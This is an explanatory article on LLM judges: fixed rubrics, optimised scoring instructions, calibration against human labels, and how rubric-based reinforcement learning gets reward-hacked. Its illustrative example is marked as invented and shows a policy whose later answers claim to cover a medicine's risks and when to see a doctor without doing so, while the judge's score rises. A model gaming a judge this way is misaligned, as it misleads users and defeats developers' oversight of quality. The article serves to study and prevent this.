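# Fixed rubrics and optimised judge instructions: preventing reward hacking of LLM judges

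## What is an LLM judge, and what does it mean to game one?

An LLM judge is a large language model (a system trained to produce text) that scores or compares the outputs of another model. Developers use judges to test chatbots, to pick the best of several drafts and to supply the reward that trains new models. The judge's prompt has two parts. The rubric states what counts as a good output, usually as a list of weighted criteria. A constitution, which is a general set of principles, plays the same role across many tasks. The other part, the scoring instructions, covers how to read the output, what evidence to require, how to use the scale and in what order to answer. Some designs keep the rubric fixed and optimise only the scoring instructions, so that the standard cannot drift towards whatever is easy to satisfy.

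Some tasks need no LLM judge because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result or run code against tests. Training on such checks works well, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Advice about a medicine has no such answer key. It has to be accurate, complete, safe and readable, and two good replies may be worded very differently. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, often miss meaning and coherence, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025), and human graders are expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave early support for using LLMs as judges instead. It found that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed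 with each other. That finding concerned chatbot answers and may not carry over to other tasks. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of language-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies with an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

### What goes into a verdict

Suppose someone asks a health chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen every day for back pain?" A rubric for the answer might hold three criteria:

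- names the main risk of the medicine (here, bleeding in the stomach): 5 points
- says when to see a doctor: 3 points
- stays brief: 2 points

An answer of two sentences that warns of stomach bleeding and stops there earns the points for the risk and for brevity, but none for the doctor. Its normalised weighted score is the points earned divided by the points available:

(5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 7/10 = 0.7

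In general, the score is Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is the judge's verdict on it, either 1 or 0. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between questions whose rubrics differ in length. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge all the criteria at once and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. Models trained on that rating did better overall, but a weighted sum is easier to inspect because each point traces back to a criterion.

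Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call yes-or-no criteria like these atomic. Analytic rubrics grade each dimension separately, and holistic ones give one overall judgement. According to the survey, a rubric's criteria are explicit, organised, separable from one another, and open to independent and reproducible checking. "Stays brief" is hard to check reproducibly because it doesn't specify what the response's length should be compared with.

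Scoring instructions specify details such as the rating scale and the order of answering, and in practice they often appear in the same paragraph as the criteria. For example, a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines three rubric criteria (helpfulness, accuracy and clarity) with scoring instructions to rate from 1 to 10 and to write a step-by-step analysis before giving a whole number.

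A judge's instructions can change a score even when the rubric stays the same. For example, suppose the reply is "Usually fine for a few days, though it can be hard on the stomach." If the instructions let the judge credit an implied warning, the reply earns the points for risk and brevity, 0.7. If they require an explicit mention of bleeding, it earns only the points for brevity, 0.2. The instructions have changed the applied standard, which is the standard the judge uses in practice and can differ from the text of the rubric.

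Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a function of the question, the output and the rubric. Adding the scoring instructions gives

J(x, y, R, I)

where x is the question, y the output, R the rubric and I the scoring instructions. The judge model, meaning the trained network that reads all this, stays constant and so needs no letter of its own.

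Measurements support both choices. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models mark 600 answers as right or wrong against known solutions, using prompts at three levels of detail. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and rarely depended on the design. Leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer, dropped by 28.9 percentage points under detailed prompts. Changing the model shifted leniency by up to 56.1 points, so a change in verdicts can be attributed to the instructions only if the model stays the same. A provider's update to the model can also cause judge drift, in which a judge's verdicts on the same outputs change over time.

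Developers choose between two versions of I by comparing the judge's verdicts with reference labels, which are human or otherwise trusted verdicts on the same outputs. They optimise the instructions on a set of labelled examples called the calibration set. Human labellers can disagree with each other. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked people to rate sentences from 1 to 7, agreement on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.86 for sentiment but only 0.68 for toxicity.

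### From a score to a training signal

The policy is the model or prompted system that developers optimise to raise the judge's scores for its outputs. An optimiser is any procedure that changes a policy or a prompt to raise a chosen measure.

In reinforcement learning, the optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Gunjal and colleagues had their policy write 16 answers to each question and a judge score every one. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compared the answers in each group by subtracting the group's mean score from each answer's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers about ibuprofen score 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, the mean is 0.6, so the update makes answers like the last two more likely and answers like the first two less likely. The update depends only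 on the scores, so an answer that receives an undeserved 1.0 is reinforced as strongly as one that deserves it.

Prompt optimisation rewrites the policy's prompt without changing its parameters. *GEPA* (2025), for example, describes an optimiser that improves the prompt using a language model's written reflections on earlier attempts. Such an optimiser can use the judge's score to decide which revisions to keep. In best-of-n sampling, which is simpler, the policy writes n answers, the judge scores them, and the system returns the top one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares optimisation through weights, selection and prompts, and argues that all three can exploit an evaluator's mistakes.

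### How the score can rise while quality falls

Wang and colleagues split the judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random variation in the judge's scores. Bias is systematic error, such as higher scores for length, flattery or a confident tone that adds nothing to the output's quality. True quality is what the rubric's writers wanted to measure. To simplify the arithmetic, this example assumes that true quality equals the score a careful, informed reader would give under the same three criteria, and that noise is zero. Training on the ibuprofen question might then go as follows.

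| Stage | The policy's answer | Judge's score | True quality | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Warns of stomach bleeding in two sentences | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Midway | Warns of bleeding and says when to see a doctor, at too great a length | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Late | Announces briefly that it covers the main risk and when to seek help, then covers neither | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The score rises throughout, but quality rises only at first and then collapses, because the judge gives a response credit for saying it does something even when it doesn't. Reward hacking is this later stage, in which the measured score rises while the quality it should measure stays flat or falls. The numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues produced the same kind of divergence in real training runs with a judge deliberately biased towards self-praise.

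Even a careful reader who applies the rubric correctly can give a bad answer full marks. A brief answer that names the risk, says when to see a doctor and recommends a dangerous dose would score 1.0, because no criterion mentions the dose. If true quality means good medical advice, the bias term also includes this error, even though the judge misread nothing.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) traces the law to economic policy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adds that strong optimisation tends to satisfy the reward signal instead of the real objective when the signal is learnable and easier to satisfy than the objective. For example, announcing a warning about ibuprofen is easier than giving one because it requires no knowledge of the drug.

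Researchers define reward hacking in different ways. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) considers whether it is possible at all. It calls a measured reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite order. In its example, a robot can clean three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, though their true values are 1 and 2. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so an incomplete measure can be safe. But the paper also proves that when policies can choose randomly between actions, as language models do between words, a reversal always exists unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof establishes only that the worse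 policy exists, and training may never reach it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimisation that leaves a policy with lower true reward than it had when training began. The ibuprofen run qualifies because quality started at 0.7 and ended at 0.2. If quality had only slipped from a peak of 0.8 to 0.75, the run would not qualify, because it would have ended above its starting point. It would still be reward hacking under Wang and colleagues' definition, which is rising bias while quality stalls or falls. A drop from the peak is the more useful warning for a developer deciding when to stop training.

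It also matters which of the error terms does the damage. Noise alone does little. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the case in which the score equals quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a higher score then yields an expected gain in quality of

gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

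where Var is the variance, the spread of each quantity. If the two variances are equal, a rise of 0.2 in the score brings a rise of 0.1 in quality. The developer gets less than the score promises, but quality never falls. A constant bias is harmless too: a judge that adds 0.1 to every answer leaves their order untouched. The decline in the ibuprofen example needs a bias that varies with the output, so that the optimiser can find the outputs on which it is large.

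### The gold judge

Nobody can observe true quality outside an invented example, so researchers use two judges. The training judge supplies the score that the optimiser raises. The gold judge, which is separate and stronger, only checks the result.

The term goes back to an economy measure. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far one can safely optimise against a learned scorer, but the human labels for such a study would have cost too much. They let a large reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, stand in for the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised policies against those, and watched the large model's "gold" score rise and then fall. For best-of-n sampling the gold score followed

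gold score = d(α − βd)

where d, the square root of a statistical distance called KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The first term is the gain from optimisation and the second the growing cost of exploiting the scorer's errors. The curve peaks at d = α/2β; at twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

Cost is again the motive with LLM judges. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained against a cheap judge and used a gold judge, at 20 times the price, once every 20 training steps. In one of its medical runs, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while the gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined.

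A gold judge is still a language model with a prompt, and its verdicts have their own bias and noise. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared a strict judge built on GPT-5.1, a strong general model, with its own judge, which was aligned with physicians' verdicts. The GPT-5.1 judge marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models tested. To avoid relying on a single judge, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three frontier models from different companies. Measured against human graders, the panel's members scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy score. Human graders agree with one another about as well, but the paper still describes the panel as a stronger reference, not ground truth.

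Yang and colleagues therefore look at whether the two judges' curves diverge and ignore the size of the gap between them. A gold judge that is always too strict lowers its whole curve by a constant, but this cannot make the curve fall while the other rises. They concede that the test fails if the gold judge's errors change as the policy changes, so they also inspected individual criteria and the answers themselves. The comparison cannot detect an error that both judges share, because both scores then rise together. For example, a gold judge using the same three criteria would also award 1.0 to the answer with the dangerous dose of ibuprofen.

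## Which part of the judge stays fixed, and which part is optimised?

Dividing a judge's prompt into a rubric and scoring instructions leaves open where one text ends and the other begins. A working prompt has about eight parts, and designers disagree about some of them. For the judge of the ibuprofen answers, the parts might look like this:

| Part | In the ibuprofen judge | Usual side |
|---|---|---|
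| Criteria | Names the main risk of the medicine | Rubric |
| Weights | 5, 3 and 2 points | Rubric |
| Score anchors | Half credit for "hard on the stomach", full credit for bleeding | Disputed |
| Rules of evidence | Copy out the sentence that gives the warning | Scoring instructions |
| Examples | A sample answer with the verdict it deserves | Disputed |
| Order of reasoning and score | Write the reason first, then the verdict | Scoring instructions |
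| Output format | One number per criterion, in a form a program can read | Scoring instructions |
| Aggregation | Points earned divided by points available | Disputed |

The order in which a judge gives its score and its reasons is the easiest part to classify. It can be optimised, because changing it may make the judge more or less accurate but doesn't change what counts as a good answer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses two judges with opposite orders. One grades short ethical comments on documents and gives its scores before a brief explanation. The other rates how harmful a reply is and writes a rationale of one or two sentences before its score. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so a reason can influence the score only if it comes first. A reason written afterwards can only justify the score already given.

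Score anchors, which describe what each point on the scale means, are harder to classify as fixed or optimised. For example, the judge of ethical comments rates "specificity" from 1 to 5. A comment that only names the text's subject area gets 3, one that names particular people or events gets 4, and one that refers to particular claims or phrases gets 5. Swapping the descriptions of 3 and 4 would change what counts as specific without changing the criterion's name.

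The rule for combining scores can also reflect a decision about what matters. The same judge gives eight scores and accepts when their mean is at least 4, unless any single score is 2 or lower. A low score on any one dimension is therefore enough for rejection, so the judge must reject seven scores of 5 and one of 2, even though their mean is 4.625.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small judge model, with 7 billion parameters, could tell if customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Using a generic rubric, the judge passed 9 of 52 failed attempts. With four labelled examples and the same rubric, it passed 17, because it had become more lenient towards fluent failures. The test was small and a stronger judge might react less, but the result suggests that examples can change the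 standard a judge applies as well as the procedure it follows.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) treats examples as fixed. Its standard for political neutrality consists of named rules, each with concrete cases that pass and fail. The cases are part of the definition, much as precedents are part of the law, and nobody may swap them to improve the judge's agreement with its labels.

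One way to sort the parts is to ask whether an edit would change the verdict of a careful human grader with unlimited time. Switching from a table to a list or asking for the reason first wouldn't change it, but a new anchor, example, floor or rule of evidence could. For example, the score fell from 0.7 to 0.2 when the ibuprofen judge stopped crediting implied warnings. By this test, a developer who optimises everything except the criteria and weights is still optimising part of the standard.

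### Written principles, then tuned grading prompts

The idea of a fixed written standard for AI feedback goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which replaced human labels for harmlessness with a short list of principles. In the first stage, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a randomly chosen principle, and the researchers trained it on the rewrites. In the second stage, a model chose the better of two answers under one of the principles. The researchers used those choices to train a preference model, whose score was the reward in reinforcement learning. The principles covered what to prefer, but the model largely had to work out how to apply them.

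Two years later, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI added a separate step for tuning the grading in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They started with a policy on when and how a model should refuse, and broke it into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "it contains an apology" or "it judges the user". Rules specified which combinations of propositions were desirable for each type of request. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true, and the researchers tuned its prompts on about 500 answers they had labelled themselves. A linear formula combined the probabilities into a reward, with weights fitted to synthetic answers ranked according to the rules.

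The behaviour policy therefore stayed fixed, while the grading prompts and the weights were optimised. But in the ibuprofen rubric, the weights set how much more a warning matters than brevity, so a developer would want to keep them fixed. Fitting weights is safer when written rules already determine which answers should rank higher, as they did with the behaviour policy.

### Freezing the judge after calibration

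Minder and colleagues built their judge because they had far too much text for people to check. They were training language models from scratch and wanted the training documents to contain the reactions of an assistant with good values. So a second model, the generator, wrote short first-person comments called reflections into 51.4 million documents. Each reflection applies a constitution of 35 articles, on topics from human dignity to the concentration of power, and cites the relevant articles by number.

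Six reviewers, all co-authors of the paper, provided the reference labels. They wrote 120 reviews of 83 sample reflections. In each review, they scored the reflection on relevance, specificity, grounding in the constitution, and voice, and accepted or rejected it. The judge, Kimi K2.5, used the same four dimensions. The researchers then revised its prompt about 50 times with an AI agent that read the reviews and tested changes.

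They measured progress with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which judge and reviewers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck. Kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55, with agreement on accepting or rejecting at about 80%. These figures imply a pₑ of roughly 0.56, which is what two raters would reach if each accepted two-thirds of the reflections at random. The judge had closed a little over half of the distance between luck and perfect agreement.

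Minder and colleagues report a total improvement in kappa of 0.18, but they found that rerunning the same prompt could move kappa by about 0.13. They therefore tested one change at a time and ignored small movements. They also read the judge's reasoning and rejected edits that produced the right score for the wrong reason, which an optimiser working from the numbers alone could not do. They call the figures illustrative, and reviewers kept adding and discussing reviews while the prompt was changing. The researchers also calculated some of the kappas afterwards.

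The summary "constitution fixed, judge optimised" overstates how clear it is what stayed fixed during those 50 revisions. The paper prints one constitution and describes it as the one used throughout the work, which implies that nobody altered it to suit the judge but is weaker than a rule against doing so. The annotation guidelines, which explain how to write a reflection, did change while the reviews were coming in. The judge's final prompt also contains much that the constitution lacks. For example, a reflection must cite an article whenever the document touches on violence, slurs or deception, even in fiction or journalism, and it fails outright if it cites none. The constitution doesn't require citations; that requirement comes from the standard for reflections, which is part of the text the researchers were revising.

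The prompt also shows signs of repeated patching. One line allows a score of 3 for a reference to the constitution without the required brackets, while another caps the score at 2 when the reflection has no bracketed citation. If a reflection's only reference is unbracketed, the judge can't follow both lines, and the score depends on which one it applies.

Once the researchers were satisfied with the judge, they froze it and had an AI agent improve the candidate generators' prompts. The agent produced reflections for fresh documents, had the frozen judge score them, inspected the failures and edited the prompt, making up to about ten revisions per generator. Four finalists then annotated the same 5,000 documents. The judge accepted 95.4% of the reflections from the winner, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and 88.8% of those from the weakest finalist. Because the same judge had guided the edits, these percentages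 are only an indirect measure of how well the reflections would satisfy the six reviewers.

The winning prompt shows how much the judge's instructions mattered. Like the judge's prompt, it pairs slurs with article 2.3 and suicide with article 5.3, and it contains warnings against the same faulty citation formats. It also includes the line "This is the biggest rejection cause" about failing to cite a concern already identified. The whole applied standard reached the generator, including rules that are not in the constitution.

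### Moving the judge towards the labels

Calibration can raise kappa without improving the judge. Suppose an expert labels a source as a think tank and the judge labels it as scholarly. A developer can raise agreement by editing the judge's prompt, or by deciding on reflection that the expert was mistaken and changing the label. Changing the label leaves the judge as it was, and if this happens often, the labels come to reflect the judge's outputs instead of the expert's judgment.

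Goldfarb and colleagues rule out the second option. Their judges assess how AI systems report the news, and three groups contribute at different times. Senior experts from the project's various domains, including former intelligence directors, hospital leaders and finance executives, explain in interviews how they evaluate particular outputs. A small internal group turns the transcripts into draft standards. Specialists, most of whom were not in the first group, then apply the standards to a set of AI responses without seeing one another's verdicts.

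The standards can still change at this point. When the experts keep disagreeing, the researchers look for an ambiguous definition or a badly divided scale and revise it. They aim for agreement among the experts of at least 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha. After that, the standards and labels are final, and the researchers adjust only the judge. In each round, they work on the standard where the judge agrees least with the experts, and a person inspects a record of the judge's steps before looking at the new score. They stop when the judge's agreement with the experts no longer improves or reaches the level the experts reach with each other.

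The division between fixed and optimised parts differs from the one used for the reflections. For source quality, the judge sorts each citation into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flags outlets under state control. An expert panel wrote the formula that combines these labels into a score from 0 to 100, so aggregation is part of the fixed standard. Ordinary program code applies such rules, which prevents the model from altering them. The optimiser can change the judge's prompts and how the judge divides the task into steps.

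The researchers held out a test set of about 150 citations. Two experts who had not helped to write the standards labelled it, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.83 on source type, 0.69 on state control, 0.72 on neutrality and 0.65 on political lean. The judge was then scored against the experts' agreed labels. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms and is 1 at best, was 0.81 for source type, 0.97 for state control, 0.86 for neutrality and 0.79 for political lean. The experts' agreement on political lean fell just short of the target, and the researchers are still revising that protocol. A judge can be tuned to such labels, but it is then copying a distinction that experts do not yet draw consistently.

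Goldfarb and colleagues also tried to show that the experts were necessary. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write their own rubrics for source quality from a minimal task description. On identifying bad sources, the expert-guided judge reached a kappa of 0.79 against the experts, compared with 0.30 for Codex's system and 0.03 for Claude Code's. But the agents had neither the experts' standards nor the labelled examples, so we can't tell how much of this large gap comes from having a good fixed standard and how much from calibrating a judge to it. The experts' categories also define what counts as a bad source, which favours the judge that was given them. On the quality of whole responses, even the expert-guided judge had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts, compared with 0.16 and 0.14 for the agents' systems.

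### Locking the rubric and fitting the scale

A judge may read a rubric differently from one run to the next, even if nobody changes the rubric. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that converts the rubric into a structured file once, before grading starts, and then computes a hash of the file. A hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the file does, so anyone can confirm that two essays were graded against the same text.

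The file lists the traits to grade, a checklist for each trait and the number of quotations that a high score requires. For every checklist item the judge chooses 0, 1 or 2 and copies out supporting sentences word for word. A program looks for each quotation in the essay and discards any that it can't find. It then calculates the trait's score as

s = round(1 + (S − 1)μ)

where S is the top of the scale and μ is the average checklist mark, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Take an essay with marks of 2, 2, 1 and 2 on a six-point scale. It has 7 of 8 possible marks, so μ is 0.875 and the score is 5.375, rounded to 5. If the rules demand two valid quotations for a 5 and the program finds only one, the score drops to 4. (The numbers are invented.) The judge cannot talk its way past this limit, because the program applies it after the judge has answered.

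Hong and colleagues keep the rubric, checklist and evidence rules fixed and optimise only the last step, which converts the judge's output into a final score. Judges often use a scale differently from people, for instance by crowding their scores into the middle, so the conversion uses a formula fitted to essays with human scores. The formula first combines the trait scores with information about failed quotations into one number. It then matches percentiles, so an essay at the 90th percentile of the judge's numbers receives the score at the 90th percentile of the human scores. The matching changes how harsh the judge is but keeps its ranking of the essays.

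Hong and colleagues tested the system on argumentative essays, summaries, and essays by learners of English, using four judge models. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Their system beat three other prompting methods in all twelve combinations of text type and judge model. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, it scored 0.73 on the argumentative essays, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative. On the summaries, it led by only 0.004 to 0.03, depending on the model.

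A further experiment removed one component at a time, again with GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | Argumentative essays | Summaries | Learners' essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Without the locked rubric | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Without checking quotations | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Without fitting the scale | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Locking helps slightly on all three tasks, but removing the one component fitted to human scores reduces agreement the most on each, by more than half on the argumentative essays. The stronger argument for locking is stability, which the researchers tested by reversing the order of the criteria or rewording them. Agreement barely changed after the reversal, whereas it dropped sharply for two of the competing methods on the argumentative essays. This stability matters if developers want to attribute a change in scores to the policy rather than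 to the wording of the prompt. The judge models all date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to order even without locking.

Hashing protects the converted rubric from later changes, but it doesn't catch errors in the conversion. In Hong and colleagues' example, a language model converts the rubric under an instruction to preserve the original meaning. If it turns "correct answer with partial explanation" into a checklist item about the number of pieces of evidence, the judge applies that reinterpretation to every later essay, and the hash confirms only that it hasn't changed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that locking a rubric also preserves any vagueness or mistakes in it. They add that short quotations are poor evidence for qualities such as coherence over a whole essay, and that exact matching may reject a valid quotation because of its formatting.

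### Letting the criteria change

Quinn and colleagues take almost the opposite approach. Their system, RubricForge, rewrites the criteria and keeps the output format fixed. The judge must always return a pass or fail, a score and a one-sentence reason, and a reply that the program can't read counts as a fail. Everything else in the prompt can be revised, starting from a generic rubric. In each round, the judge grades some agent runs whose true outcome is known, and a language model reads the mistakes and proposes new criteria. The researchers keep the rubric that agrees best with the outcomes of a separate set of 26 runs, and freeze it before the final test. Agreement on that set rose from 17 runs to 20.

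Letting the criteria evolve would be reckless for medical advice, but it is reasonable in the customer-service benchmark because the standard exists outside the prompt. A program compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. The written criteria only help the judge predict the result when it can't run that comparison. One of the five evolved criteria, for example, is whether the agent fulfilled the request and got the user's confirmation. If that criterion predicted success badly, replacing it would bring the judge's verdicts closer to the standard.

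The benefit was modest. On 62 new runs, false passes fell from 9 to 6 out of 52 failures. Quinn and colleagues describe the new rate as roughly half the old one, but it is only a third lower. The rise in accuracy from 72.6% to 77.4% was not statistically significant. Failing every run would have scored 83.9%, and both rubrics found just 2 of the 10 successes. Freezing the new rubric guarantees that the judge stays the same, but this has limited value because its kappa was 0.09, which means it agreed with the true outcomes only slightly more often than chance would.

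*JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) goes further and optimises the judge as a whole program. A coding model may rewrite the judge's prompts, the code that extracts evidence from a record of the agent's actions, the calculations that adjust the score and the code that reads the answer. Only the weights of the underlying language model stay fixed throughout. The program evolves over 20 rounds on a simulated shopping site, where the true reward for buying clothes is known. The researchers then freeze it and use it to improve shopping agents on other kinds of goods, whose true rewards they keep hidden until the end.

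The baseline judge used a predefined rubric and had learned nothing from the labelled purchases. When optimisation started from an undeveloped agent, the evolved judge led to agents with an average reward of 0.79 on new tasks, compared with 0.70 for the fixed rubric. When the agents had already been optimised for clothes, the averages were closer, at 0.695 and 0.670. One purchase shows where the difference comes from. A customer wanted a rug of a certain colour, price and size, and the agent bought one that was right except for the size. The true reward was 0.83. The fixed-rubric judge predicted 0.32 and flagged both the price and the size, while the evolved judge predicted 0.83 and flagged only the size.

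None of these comparisons isolates the design in which the criteria stay fixed and the rest is optimised, so this result isn't clear evidence against fixed rubrics. The fixed-rubric judge also lacked calibration, apart from one version whose scores the researchers rescaled to match the labels. Rescaling reduced its average error on clothes from 0.158 to 0.149, compared with 0.117 for the evolved judge. Teng and colleagues ran another version in which only the judge's prompt could change, and its average reward on new tasks was 0.11 lower than the full program's. That version doesn't test a fixed rubric with optimised scoring instructions either, because the prompt contains both.

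Optimising everything worked so well because the optimiser found a formula close to the site's own reward. When Teng and colleagues removed the language model from the finished judge and ran only the evolved code, the average error was 0.115, no worse than before. In a second task, pushing a block into a target area, the optimiser recovered the scoring rule exactly in the first round. Both tasks use the same rule before and after freezing, and Teng and colleagues have not tested what happens if the rule changes. A judge that rediscovers the rule is ideal when a hidden formula defines success, but there is no such formula behind a rubric for medical advice, and the labels used to tune its judge come from people applying that rubric or a similar one.

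The table compares the designs that tune part of the judge.

| Design | Fixed | Optimised | Signal | When the judge freezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Based Rewards | Behaviour policy and its propositions | Grading prompts, weights of the reward formula | Researchers' labels; synthetic answers ranked by the rules | Before reinforcement learning |
| Minder and colleagues | Constitution (by implication) and four scoring dimensions | Judge's prompt, including rules on citation | Accept or reject verdicts from six reviewers | Before optimising the generators' prompts |
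| Goldfarb and colleagues | Expert standards with their examples and formula, once labelling ends | Judge's prompts and sequence of steps | Experts' agreed labels | When agreement stops rising or matches that between experts |
| Hong and colleagues | Converted rubric, checklist, evidence rules | Conversion to the human scale | Human scores | Rubric before grading; scale after fitting |
| Quinn and colleagues | Output format | Criteria and the rest of the prompt | True outcomes of agents' tasks | Before the test on new runs |
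| Teng and colleagues | Weights of the judge model | Prompts and all surrounding code | True rewards on the source tasks | Before guiding agents on the target tasks |

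## How are the scoring instructions optimised, and does the judge become more accurate?

Optimising the scoring instructions means searching for the wording that makes the judge's verdicts match the reference labels most often. Most recent methods have a language model read the judge's mistakes and rewrite the instructions accordingly. Some judges tuned on trustworthy labels have become more accurate on new outputs of the same kind, but other attempts left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. Nearly all of these experiments also let the optimiser change the criteria, so they test the fixed-rubric design only indirectly.

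### The optimisation loop

For the judge of the ibuprofen answers, the loop would run as follows:

1. People grade a sample of answers under the fixed rubric. Their verdicts are the reference labels.
2. The developer sets some labelled answers aside as a test set and splits the rest, the calibration set, into training and validation examples.
3. The judge grades the training examples using the current instructions.
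4. A program collects the cases where the judge and the labels disagree, along with the judge's reasoning.
5. A language model reads these cases and proposes an edit to the scoring instructions. It has no access to the rubric's text for editing.
6. The judge grades the validation examples using the edited instructions. The developer keeps the edit if agreement with the labels rises and discards it otherwise.
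7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until agreement stops rising or the budget runs out.
8. The developer freezes the instructions, runs the judge once on the test set and reports the result.

Suppose the judge accepts "it can be hard on the stomach" as a warning of bleeding and the human graders don't. The language model might propose the instruction "Give credit for a risk only if the answer names it." It might also propose "Give no credit for the phrase 'hard on the stomach'", which corrects the same mistake but doesn't cover other vague warnings. Both instructions score equally well on the training examples, so validation examples with different wording are needed to show which works better.

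The developer checks every edit against the validation examples, so the best-scoring of many candidates owes part of its score to luck. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *SPLICE* while searching for better sentiment-classification prompts. The search raised accuracy on the validation examples from 54.0% to 59.9%, but accuracy on the test set rose only from 56.2% to 56.3%. The test set must therefore stay untouched until the end. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) uses its test set only to report agreement with human scores.

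People can also write the candidate instructions. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) built 27 marking prompts by combining three levels of detail in the rubric, three kinds of advice on the distribution of marks and three scoring strategies. They tried all 27 on 153 psychology assignments from three British universities, chose the best prompt for each of three models, and reported results on 608 other assignments. For two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the prompt with the smallest error contained no rubric. An optimiser that may change anything will discard the written standard if that improves agreement, so a developer who wants to keep the standard has to prevent the optimiser from changing it.

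### How GEPA proposes and keeps candidates

*GEPA* describes a more elaborate search, which creates new prompts by revising earlier ones. The search starts with a pool containing one prompt and divides the labelled examples into a feedback set and a validation set. Each round takes a prompt from the pool and runs it on a small random batch from the feedback set. A feedback function returns a score for each example and, where possible, a written explanation. For a judge, the explanation might be a grader's note that an answer never mentions bleeding. A language model then reads the prompt, outputs, scores and explanations, identifies what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.

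GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the prompt's average score is no better than its parent's, GEPA discards it without a full evaluation. Otherwise, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on every validation example. GEPA can also merge prompts from two lines of descent. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

GEPA does not simply keep improving the prompt with the best average. Suppose the pool holds three versions of the ibuprofen judge's instructions, where 1 means that the judge's verdict matched the label:

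| Instructions | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

GEPA finds the best prompts for each answer separately. It drops C because A does at least as well on every answer and better on one. A is among the best on three answers and B on one, so GEPA picks A as the next parent with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. B is the only version that gets answer 4 right, and later versions may keep whatever makes it do so. A search that chose parents by average score would build on A and abandon B.

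Across six tasks, including mathematics and questions that require several searches, GEPA beat reinforcement learning with GRPO by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer runs of the system. None of the tasks was to calibrate a judge, so these results show that GEPA searches efficiently but not that it makes judges more accurate. GEPA also has no way to protect part of a prompt, so a developer who wants a fixed rubric would have to give it to the judge separately from the text that GEPA rewrites.

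### Measuring the improvement with Cohen's kappa

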